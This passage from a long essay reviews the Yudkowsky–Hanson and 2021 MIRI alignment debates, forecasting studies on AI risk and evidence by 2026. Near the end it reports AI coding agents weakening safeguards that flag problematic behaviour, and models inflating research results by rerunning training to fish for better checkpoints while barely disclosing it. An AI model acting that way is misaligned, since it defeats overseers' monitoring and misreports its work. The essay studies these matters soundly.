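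But Alexander explained Yudkowsky's worry much better than Shah did. He imagined GPT-∞, a version of GPT-3 that is infinitely good at predicting text. If you gave it the opening of a paper that solved alignment, it would write the rest. That sounds safe, but GPT-∞ could also correctly continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did next in our world, so it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. Somebody would only have to connect that model to the outside world. Alexander added that this was less bad than many scenarios, because GPT-∞ isn't trying to make the connection. The remaining danger is that training might create the connection by accident, if acting like the agent earned a higher score.

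Shah's corrected version is the best short guide to what each man was prepared to defend in January 2022, though it doesn't explain why it would be so dangerous for an AI to do useful alignment research. Only the log includes Yudkowsky's comparison of that research with mathematics and analysing data from a particle collider, which he thought an AI might do more safely. Readers need that comparison to see that his claim was about particular kinds of work.

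### What the speakers' corrections did

The emails also improved other parts of the summary. Shah had written that catastrophe was likely "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't divide up the problem like that, and that Shah was ruling out a large share of the possible solutions. Shah accepted his suggestion to say instead that people should expect a catastrophe "by default".

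One correction made the summary less faithful to the log. In September Yudkowsky said that an AI that only writes plans for imaginary situations might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Shah's draft called this an improvement, "but not a big one". Yudkowsky objected by email that it would be no significant improvement if people meant to use the plans for something powerful enough to save the world. The published summary doesn't mention any improvement. Alexander, working from the log, quoted the concession in full.

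Both versions reflect what Yudkowsky thought, but in the log he was comparing two designs, and in the email he was asking whether the safer one would be safe enough. Speakers who correct a summary tend to bring it closer to what they now want to emphasise. The corrected summary is therefore a better guide to their current position than to what they conceded under questioning.

Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a summary should interpret. Shah had called the argument Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky objected. In a preface to the log, Yudkowsky suggested, for example, changing "Eliezer's main reply is" to "Eliezer replied that", because calling a reply his main one means guessing what he was thinking rather than reporting what somebody observed.

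Shah agreed to write "his argument in this dialogue", but he still wanted to know whether there was a main argument, because he thought that would help him and his readers navigate the discussion. The rule protects speakers from having a passing remark turned into their central belief. But people who ask for a summary usually want to know which points matter most, and a summariser who follows the rule strictly can't tell them.

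### From lists to maps

Some summaries leave out the arguments and list only the questions in dispute. Bensinger made such a list in March 2022, after someone asked why the conversations mattered when nearly everyone already put the chance of AI killing everyone above 5%. Shah answered that he wanted to learn how other people thought AI worked, not to change anybody's probability of doom. If he came to believe Yudkowsky's account, he said, it would completely change what he worked on.

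Bensinger agreed and listed 16 entries under five headings: alignment, deployment, the spread of information, the path to AGI, and the actors involved. They range from how hard alignment is to whether a startup or a government will build AGI first. The list doesn't give anyone's answers or explain how one answer affects another, but it is short enough for others to reuse easily. The next day, a sceptical blogger who had read only "bits and pieces" of the conversations reprinted it in *What is AI alignment about?* (2022).

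A crux map also shows how the disagreements connect. In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Shah published a diagram of key hypotheses in AI alignment on the Alignment Forum. Its boxes contain disputed questions, possible scenarios and research approaches. Arrows connect the boxes, and many are labelled with an answer such as yes or no. One question is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who answers no will be more drawn to Drexler's picture of many separate AI services. Cottier and Shah warned that an arrow means one answer supports another, not that it proves it.

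Rice's guess at the cruxes between Ngo and Yudkowsky can serve as a very small map with two nodes.

1. Will there be a long period when AI is useful but not yet dangerous?
2. Can AI of that kind protect the world from dangerous AI?

Ngo answers yes to both questions, which leads to the hope that early AIs will do much of the work. Yudkowsky answers probably not to the first and no to the second, so he expects people will have to align a very powerful AI with little practice. The map also has a third path, yes and then no, for someone who expects plenty of time to practise on weaker AIs but still thinks people will eventually have to rely on a dangerous one. That person agrees with Ngo about the future of AI and with Yudkowsky about what survival will take.

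Cottier, Rice and others later expanded the 2019 diagram in the Modelling Transformative AI Risks project. They built a software model in which users can enter their own probabilities and see how these affect the outcome. Numbers make a map more precise, but they also make missing arrows matter more. Suppose you think the answer to each of Rice's two questions has a 50% chance of being no. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are no is 25%. But Yudkowsky answers no to both for the same reason, that hard enough work requires dangerous ways of thinking. If you think that reason has a 50% chance of being right and would settle both questions, the chance that both answers are no is at least 50%.

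A mapmaker can fix this by adding a node for the shared reason, with arrows to both questions. But someone has to state that reason clearly first, and Ngo spent several sessions trying to get Yudkowsky to do so.

Maps are even less suited to showing differences in how people reason. A map can include a question about method, such as how precise a theory of rational agents can be, but people still have to answer one question at a time and combine the answers. Shah, by contrast, said he tried to base his probabilities on specific futures he found plausible. Yudkowsky often objected that a combination of answers was impossible, or that the question divided the subject in the wrong place, as he did when Shah wrote about constraining an AI's goals. If that phrase had been a node on a map, answering either yes or no would have misrepresented his view.

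Prose can convey points that would be hard to show with an arrow on a map. For example, the competition entry retells Soares's remark that each side had trouble using the other's model. Yudkowsky and Bensinger couldn't apply gradualism without making bad predictions about people like Steve Jobs, while Christiano and Karnofsky couldn't apply the opposite view without making bad predictions about startups.

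*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* asks readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how likely they think various disputed statements are to be true, in order to map where people in the field agree and disagree. One commenter objected that their own answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how they defined the terms. They suggested making each statement precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus, though they accepted that fewer people would then take part. A poll about "discontinuity" would have recorded Grace's and Soares's answers without showing that they meant different things by the word.

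### A machine's summary of a summary

Language models now write summaries too. Pablo Stafforini's website has a bibliography entry for Alexander's essay that includes an abstract labelled as AI-generated. The abstract condenses the essay, itself a summary, and anyone can check it against both the essay and the log.

The abstract gets the subject right and is pleasant to read, but it describes Yudkowsky as arguing that the line between "tool" and "agent" blurs as AIs grow more sophisticated. Those are Alexander's terms, and he told readers that Ngo and Yudkowsky were using different ones. The abstract also loses Yudkowsky's point that a planner for imaginary situations could become dangerous without getting any more sophisticated.

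The abstract concludes that the debate "highlights the need for further research", which is generic and gives a misleading idea of Yudkowsky's outlook. According to MIRI's index page, he thought at the time that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and had no research ideas that seemed promising to him. He did want to find exceptional new researchers, so the conclusion isn't exactly false, but it doesn't show that he expected the research to fail.

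One undated abstract isn't enough to judge what current models can do, and human summarisers made similar mistakes. Alexander and Shah both described Ngo's AIs as narrower than Ngo intended. Shah learned of his mistake by sending Ngo his draft before publishing it, and people could check a machine's summary the same way.

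## Did the exchanges change anyone's mind?

Shah understood Yudkowsky's beliefs more accurately after correcting his newsletter draft, but he wasn't persuaded by them. An exchange may improve only each side's account of the other. The two sides may also agree on their crux and still give opposite answers to it. Agreement on the conclusion is harder to reach and is rare in the published debates.

### What the debaters said afterwards

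Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have said that the other changed his view of takeoff. Yudkowsky admitted to Ngo in 2021 that he had missed something about self-improvement, but he was responding to events in AI since 2008. They did come closer to agreeing on what the question was, because Hanson's key question in 2011, about undiscovered insights, overlaps with Yudkowsky's in 2013, about the returns on investing in thinking.

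The 2021 conversations produced more small concessions, from Christiano about Go and from Yudkowsky about Atari games. Shah also found that he had misread part of Yudkowsky's position. Ngo, who had expected his views to shift somewhat, later wrote that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence weren't "too implausible", but didn't seem compelling enough to justify how heavily Yudkowsky relied on them.

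None of these four seems to have said that the conversations changed his overall estimate of the danger. Christiano said in advance how much an Olympiad gold medal would change his view, but he was promising to respond to a result rather than an argument. The larger changes that debaters reported also followed results. Ngo changed his view of language models after seeing the GPT models, and Cotra shortened her forecast mainly because of progress in AI agents. Still, people forget who first gave them an idea, and small changes are easy to miss when nobody records estimates before and after.

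### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament that recorded 169 people's forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

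The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another thought discussion had declined as the tournament went on.

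### Eight weeks on one question

FRI designed its next study partly to test these explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran through April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

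The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

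The concerned participants' explanations suggest that their opponents did little to persuade them. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited government and public reactions to AI in the months after GPT-4's release. Another went from 65% to 55% after the discussions, but only by moving ten points to futures in which AI takes over without soon causing extinction.

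Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one changed theirs only to correct a typing error. One of the five had said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then concluded that a forecast they expected to raise was already too low, and increased it tenfold to 0.00001%.

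Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned group gave very similar accounts of both cases. So people can describe an opposing view well and remain about 20 percentage points away from it. But because the question was asked only at the end, the answers can't show how much the discussions had improved anyone's understanding.

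### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". Together with their current forecast of a catastrophe, these estimates determine how likely they should think one is if the answer is "no".

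In an ideal case from the study, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the risk will be 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. Finding out whether it happens will bring their estimates within a percentage point of each other, which makes the growth question a numerical version of Sabien's double crux.

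The best real question was much weaker. It was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
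| Yael's estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael thought a "yes" 31.5% likely and Blake thought it 15% likely. To combine these, the researchers convert each probability to odds, multiply the two odds and take the square root:

√(0.460 × 0.176) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%

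The expected gap once the answer is known is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer should close about one point of the 22.7-point gap, or a little under 5%. A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, so they can expect to converge only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael.

The expected narrowing also depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely a "yes" is. If a person's forecasts are consistent, their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average out to their present estimate. Yael's average out to 22.9%, given Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", and the same holds for Blake with Blake's own figures. If they had agreed on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap would have stayed at exactly 22.7 points.

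The published score is slightly different because the researchers didn't want to treat a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as trivial. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. For two estimates *p* and *q*, their measure comes to

D = (p − q) · log₁₀[p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)]

For Blake and Yael, D is 0.493 now, and its expected value after the answer is 0.466, a fall of about 5.3%. The study gives 5.35%.

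Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question. Answering it would close 23% of the gap between two other participants and widen the gap between some pairs. But one of its two versions was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

### Whose change of mind would count

The researchers also scored each question by how much its answer would change one person's forecast, regardless of its effect on the gap between the groups. The table gives median forecasts for some of these questions. For comparison, the groups started at 25% and 0.10%.

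| Question for 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers have declared war on each other and fought for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
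| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

The five researchers were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda. The first four took part in the MIRI conversations, so the concerned group would treat a change of mind by the debaters as very strong evidence. The median sceptic would ignore it. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they weren't convincing now, they might not be convincing after changing sides either. For the median pair, the answer to this question should widen the disagreement by about 10%. The sceptics most wanted to know whether other superforecasters had become worried.

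Economic growth, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed at length, was a poor crux. The median member of either group would not change their estimate of the risk if US growth reached 4%. World growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would be more informative, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. One of the eight reasoned that such growth would require people to have learned to control very powerful AI. A bet on growth could therefore have a clear winner without bringing the loser closer to the winner's view of the danger.

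Some of the disagreement was about timing. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups also differed, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had, over how much to trust a long theoretical argument about something unprecedented.

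These scores are based on the assumption that people can predict how they will change their minds, and the study gives reasons to doubt it. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on whether AI would cause two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes" was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several of them lowered their estimates during the project and gave political attention as the reason.

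### What later checks found

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), FRI scored the tournament's predictions on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, experts had assigned 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, experts had assigned 25% and superforecasters 7.2%. Experts had also expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035, but it happened in 2025.

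The experts did better on these AI questions, which is some reason to trust their near-term forecasts about AI more. But it needn't change a sceptic's mind about extinction. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic thought the risk would be only 0.12% even if AI was solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues returned to the problem in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

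Language models may make better cruxes easier to find. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), the researchers instruct a model to break a forecasting question into four to eight smaller ones on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, concentrating on those that would move the forecast most. Blake and Yael's figures show why both conditions matter. But even if a model finds a good crux, people may not accept the answer.

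### Do the findings apply to senior researchers?

Changing their minds should have been easier for FRI's participants than for people who debate in public. FRI looked for collaborative people, paid them for their time, and gave them false names in the report, so readers couldn't compare their new views with their earlier writing. Their views still changed little, so public arguments probably don't often move someone who has defended a position under their own name for ten years.

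The comparison isn't exact, though. FRI brought together people who thought catastrophe very unlikely and people who thought it a serious possibility. Christiano, Ngo and Shah already agreed with Yudkowsky that AI might kill everyone, and shared much of the technical background. They could argue about particular mechanisms instead of whether to take theoretical arguments seriously, which may be why their logs contain so many small concessions. Public commitments can also help people change their minds, because an announced bet is hard to forget when it goes wrong.

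Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration on their own research report more changes of mind. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said someone had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The sample overstates the method's success, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. These scholars could also run an experiment together, while people arguing about AI in 2100 have to wait for much of their evidence.

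Persuading an opponent may be the wrong test of a public debate. Live audiences have shifted by a few percentage points, and readers with no stated position to defend can change their minds without telling anyone. FRI's studies measured only the debaters, so they don't show how often readers change their minds.

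## How have the debaters' claims held up?

The debaters rarely persuaded one another, but by December 2026 events had tested some of their claims. The table lists five claims from the 2008 debate and five from the 2021 conversations. "Partly tested" means that some relevant evidence exists, but the situation that would settle the claim, usually the existence of a much more powerful AI, has not occurred.

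| Who and when | Claim | What had happened by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Brain emulations will probably come before human-level AI | AI does a lot of skilled intellectual work, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain | All but settled, for Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI projects will find it hard to use one another's improvements | Most leading systems share a basic design, and developers borrow constantly | Settled for human developers, for Hanson |
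| Hanson, 2008 | Accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture | Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, but a Go program did better without human games | Partly tested, contested |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Better algorithms matter more than more computing power | Progress has used rapidly growing amounts of computing power | Partly tested, favours Hanson |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One self-improving AI could outrun everyone else within weeks or hours | Several companies have comparable AIs, and people still direct the research | Open |
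| Christiano, 2021 | AI will advance through heavy investment in a crowded field, not a neglected insight | Very fast progress, from companies everyone was already watching | Partly tested, favours Christiano |
| Christiano, 2018 and 2021 | World output will double over four years before it doubles in one | Growth is still about 3% a year | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Governments will probably prepare for AGI as badly as they did for Covid | Some forceful action against single companies, but no joint control of AI projects | Partly tested |
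| Ngo, 2021 | AI can help greatly with research, including alignment research, before it is very dangerous | Agents do much of the routine work, but judge ideas less well than experts | Partly tested, contested |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | An AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour | Some alignment training carries over, and some changes behaviour only narrowly | Partly tested |

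### The 2008 debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong user searched the debate's 700-page ebook for predictions that events had tested by 2023. The user asked whether each outcome would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, and concluded that Hanson had done a little better.

Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation. He deserves only a little credit, because Hanson had thought emulation only slightly more likely to come first, and both men gave very wide date ranges. But much of Hanson's picture of competing firms was about the cost of running emulations, and Astral Codex Ten judged that slow progress in brain uploading had probably made his position less relevant. Yudkowsky was also right about Cyc, whose hand-written knowledge Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc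 might contain too little knowledge or store it in the wrong form.

Hanson's most successful prediction was that improvements would spread from one project to another. Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs of the same design would struggle to share what they learned, because if each formed its own concept of an apple, they would effectively think in different languages. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did after an early period that included steam cars. They have largely converged on the transformer, and a better transformer can help with speech, images and text. Developers can also average the learned numbers inside two related image generators and get a sensible mixture. But all of this sharing is between people. If an AI redesigned itself in secret, which was the case Yudkowsky cared about most, its improvements might spread much less.

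Yudkowsky's forecast about computing power looks worse. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. According to the LessWrong post, the computing power developers used for training then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky told Ngo that researchers relied on so much computing because of their own limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right about what is possible, but anyone who had used his view to forecast the next decade would have been badly surprised.

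The claim about accumulated knowledge is harder to judge, and each side can make a plausible case. Yudkowsky's starts with AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned Go without any human games and overtook the programs that had used them. He wrote that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result, although Hanson's view implied that such knowledge would prevent rapid gains in AI. He later counted GPT-3 in his favour too, because a fairly simple network had learned to do many different things, and he thought Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each subject. He concluded that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning that it was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

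Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. His side can add that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a game with hidden information, needed human games to get started. Language models became general by training on a large share of everything people have written, about as much accumulated content as anyone could supply.

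These stories are mostly compatible. The architecture turned out to be simple, and it needed an enormous amount of human content. Hanson was right that content would matter but wrong about how machines would acquire it. Whether Yudkowsky predicted the simplicity is less clear. He remembered telling Hanson that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the LessWrong user searched the ebook and couldn't find this argument. The closest passage says that a human-level AI could learn many different jobs, which is a claim about the breadth of its abilities rather than the simplicity of its architecture.

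Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about how many insights it would take to get from the AI of 2008 to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said about ten, and perhaps only one or two important ones. The LessWrong user sided with Hanson on this, partly because Sam Altman of OpenAI had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy tricks that later developers remove. The commenter was willing to bet that within two or three years, somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights.

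Readers also questioned the scoring. One who had skimmed *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that Hanson would have rejected its interpretations of his predictions. Another compared some of the predictions to astrology, since people were still arguing about what they meant after the events. Yudkowsky has claimed that events bore out his views better than Hanson's. The post advises ignoring anyone who claims a great record without pointing to specific predictions, and this advice would apply equally to Hanson.

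### How fast, and how smoothly?

In 2021 Christiano expected AI to advance fairly steadily as more people invested in it, while Yudkowsky thought the crucial step might be an insight that most investors had missed. One of the most dramatic results since then comes from Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The best AI scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

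Percentages can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and they may have done so here. In odds, the score went from 1:19 to about 41:1. If the odds had grown at a constant rate, the score would have been about 59% halfway through those 14 months. Two scores aren't enough to show whether progress was that regular. The speed fits Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs would pass through the range of human ability faster and faster. But the result came from OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in a very crowded field, where Christiano expected progress to come from.

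Measurements of AI research itself are more relevant to takeoff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AIs choose experiments. An AI gets a research problem, such as selecting training data for a language model, and describes an experiment. A second AI writes and runs the code, and the first AI reads the results and plans the next experiment. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on a powerful chip or after five days, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same eight tasks, at least two per task, and compared the AIs with the best human attempt.

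The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and an AI needs ten, the AI's multiplier is two. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Until December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months. If that pace continued, the multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year.

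Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good the final results were, regardless of how long they took. That score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. AIs are therefore reaching a given result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is improving no faster than before. People who expect runaway recursive self-improvement can cite the gain in speed, while those who expect diminishing returns can cite the unchanged pace of improvement in quality.

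The acceleration doesn't distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's as well as it might seem to, because Christiano also expected AI to speed up research at an increasing rate. He expected a period of useful but weaker AI to come first, and there has been such a period.

In 2013, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction and raised the question of whether the feedback can sustain itself. Two recent estimates differ widely. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, the probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to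 sustain itself.

In Yudkowsky's terms, Naam's estimate would correspond to a multiplication factor of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an initial gain of 1 leads to a further 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25, which would be an "intelligence fizzle". Naam added that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data were needed. Jaffe and Sherburn called their own substitution naive. It assumes that an AI's efficiency on eight tasks with quick feedback also applies to research at the leading companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so the gap between the two estimates may not close soon.

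No single project has pulled away from the others so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both have leading models, and Yudkowsky's old image of a "brain in a box in a basement" looks wrong about who builds them. But his prediction was about a self-improving AI, and nobody has reported one that works without people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic stressed in June 2026 that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help. Anthropic also reported, however, that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work, and that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

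AI has had little visible effect on economic growth so far. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, while Christiano's slow takeoff requires about 19% a year for four years. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until a sudden takeoff, so the 2025 figure fits his prediction. Christiano can answer that he never expected the acceleration to have started by 2026. Ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence for either of them, although it looked like a clear test in 2021.

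Christiano's test may also measure the wrong thing. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that AI could improve smoothly and still go from transforming research to far exceeding humans within a year. If the first level takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train and the second takes 10³⁴, a company that can afford the first may be able to afford the second very soon afterwards. The economy would then have little time to respond, even though the technology had improved smoothly. The commenter preferred to ask how long the useful period would last before AI became far superhuman.

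### Help with research before danger

Ngo's hope depends on a period when AI can help with alignment but is not yet very dangerous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's own work. According to EconoTimes' summary of the main figures, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

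OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they asked the agents to do. The success rate could rise even if the agents hadn't improved, because researchers had learned which tasks suited them, or it could understate the agents' improvement if researchers had started giving them harder tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. When OpenAI asked its researchers hypothetically what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

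Whole research projects have been much harder for AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method that matched the gains from a recent human method neither had seen. After allowing for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of those gains, mostly by copying older ideas. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training and still failed to match it fully, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out a good idea.

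This conflicts with *TasteVal* less than it seems to. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their AIs a fixed problem, a reliable score after every experiment and a separate programmer. Epoch AI asked for an original method and left everything else to the agent. The two main models it tested were also older than Opus 5.5.

AIs seem to be weakest at judging which research is worth doing, and alignment researchers need that skill badly because they often can't score the results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Chance is 50%, so the model had about a third of the human advantage over guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers published by researchers in the same fields. The AI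 agents were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into the specific approaches its researchers later tried.

Ngo and Christiano could reasonably claim that this evidence supports them. AI does a large share of useful research work and has not taken over the world. The AIs of 2026 also fit well into the "half-capable" period that, according to Soares, Yudkowsky didn't expect to last long. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at programming and proving theorems before they were dangerous in the way Yudkowsky feared, and the progress in mathematics fits that prediction.

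Yudkowsky would probably answer that none of this work is the kind he called dangerous. He always accepted that weak AIs could do limited tasks safely. His claim was about research good enough to solve alignment, and the AIs are still poor at the judgement this requires. He could also point out that warning signs have appeared before AIs can do such research. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The models in Epoch AI's test inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

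That last result bears on Christiano's argument that checking research is much easier than doing it. Owen and Bye's team caught the problem, but only by examining every claim, which made the help less valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also bears on whether AI becomes helpful before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI treated the models as highly capable in the areas of cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. By OpenAI's thresholds, AI became dangerous in some respects before it became very good at improving AI. But these dangers come mostly from people misusing AI, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky were arguing about AIs that would act against people on their own.

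Overall, the evidence counts against anyone who expected no useful period, but less against Yudkowsky, who had said his model allowed for one. Neither side has yet seen an AI that could do most of the work of solving alignment.

### Good behaviour and governments

Yudkowsky told Shah that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations while its corrigibility would not. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own bad behaviour in a set of fictional situations. The effect of the training carried over from giving advice to acting, as Shah might have hoped. Training models on cases resembling the test instead improved their results on the test but not in separate audits. This is closer to what Yudkowsky feared, since anyone who looked only at the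 test score would have thought the training had worked.

In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often affected only a narrow range of situations. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet rely on that. None of these models was powerful enough to escape human control permanently, so the experiments don't test the transition that worried Yudkowsky most.

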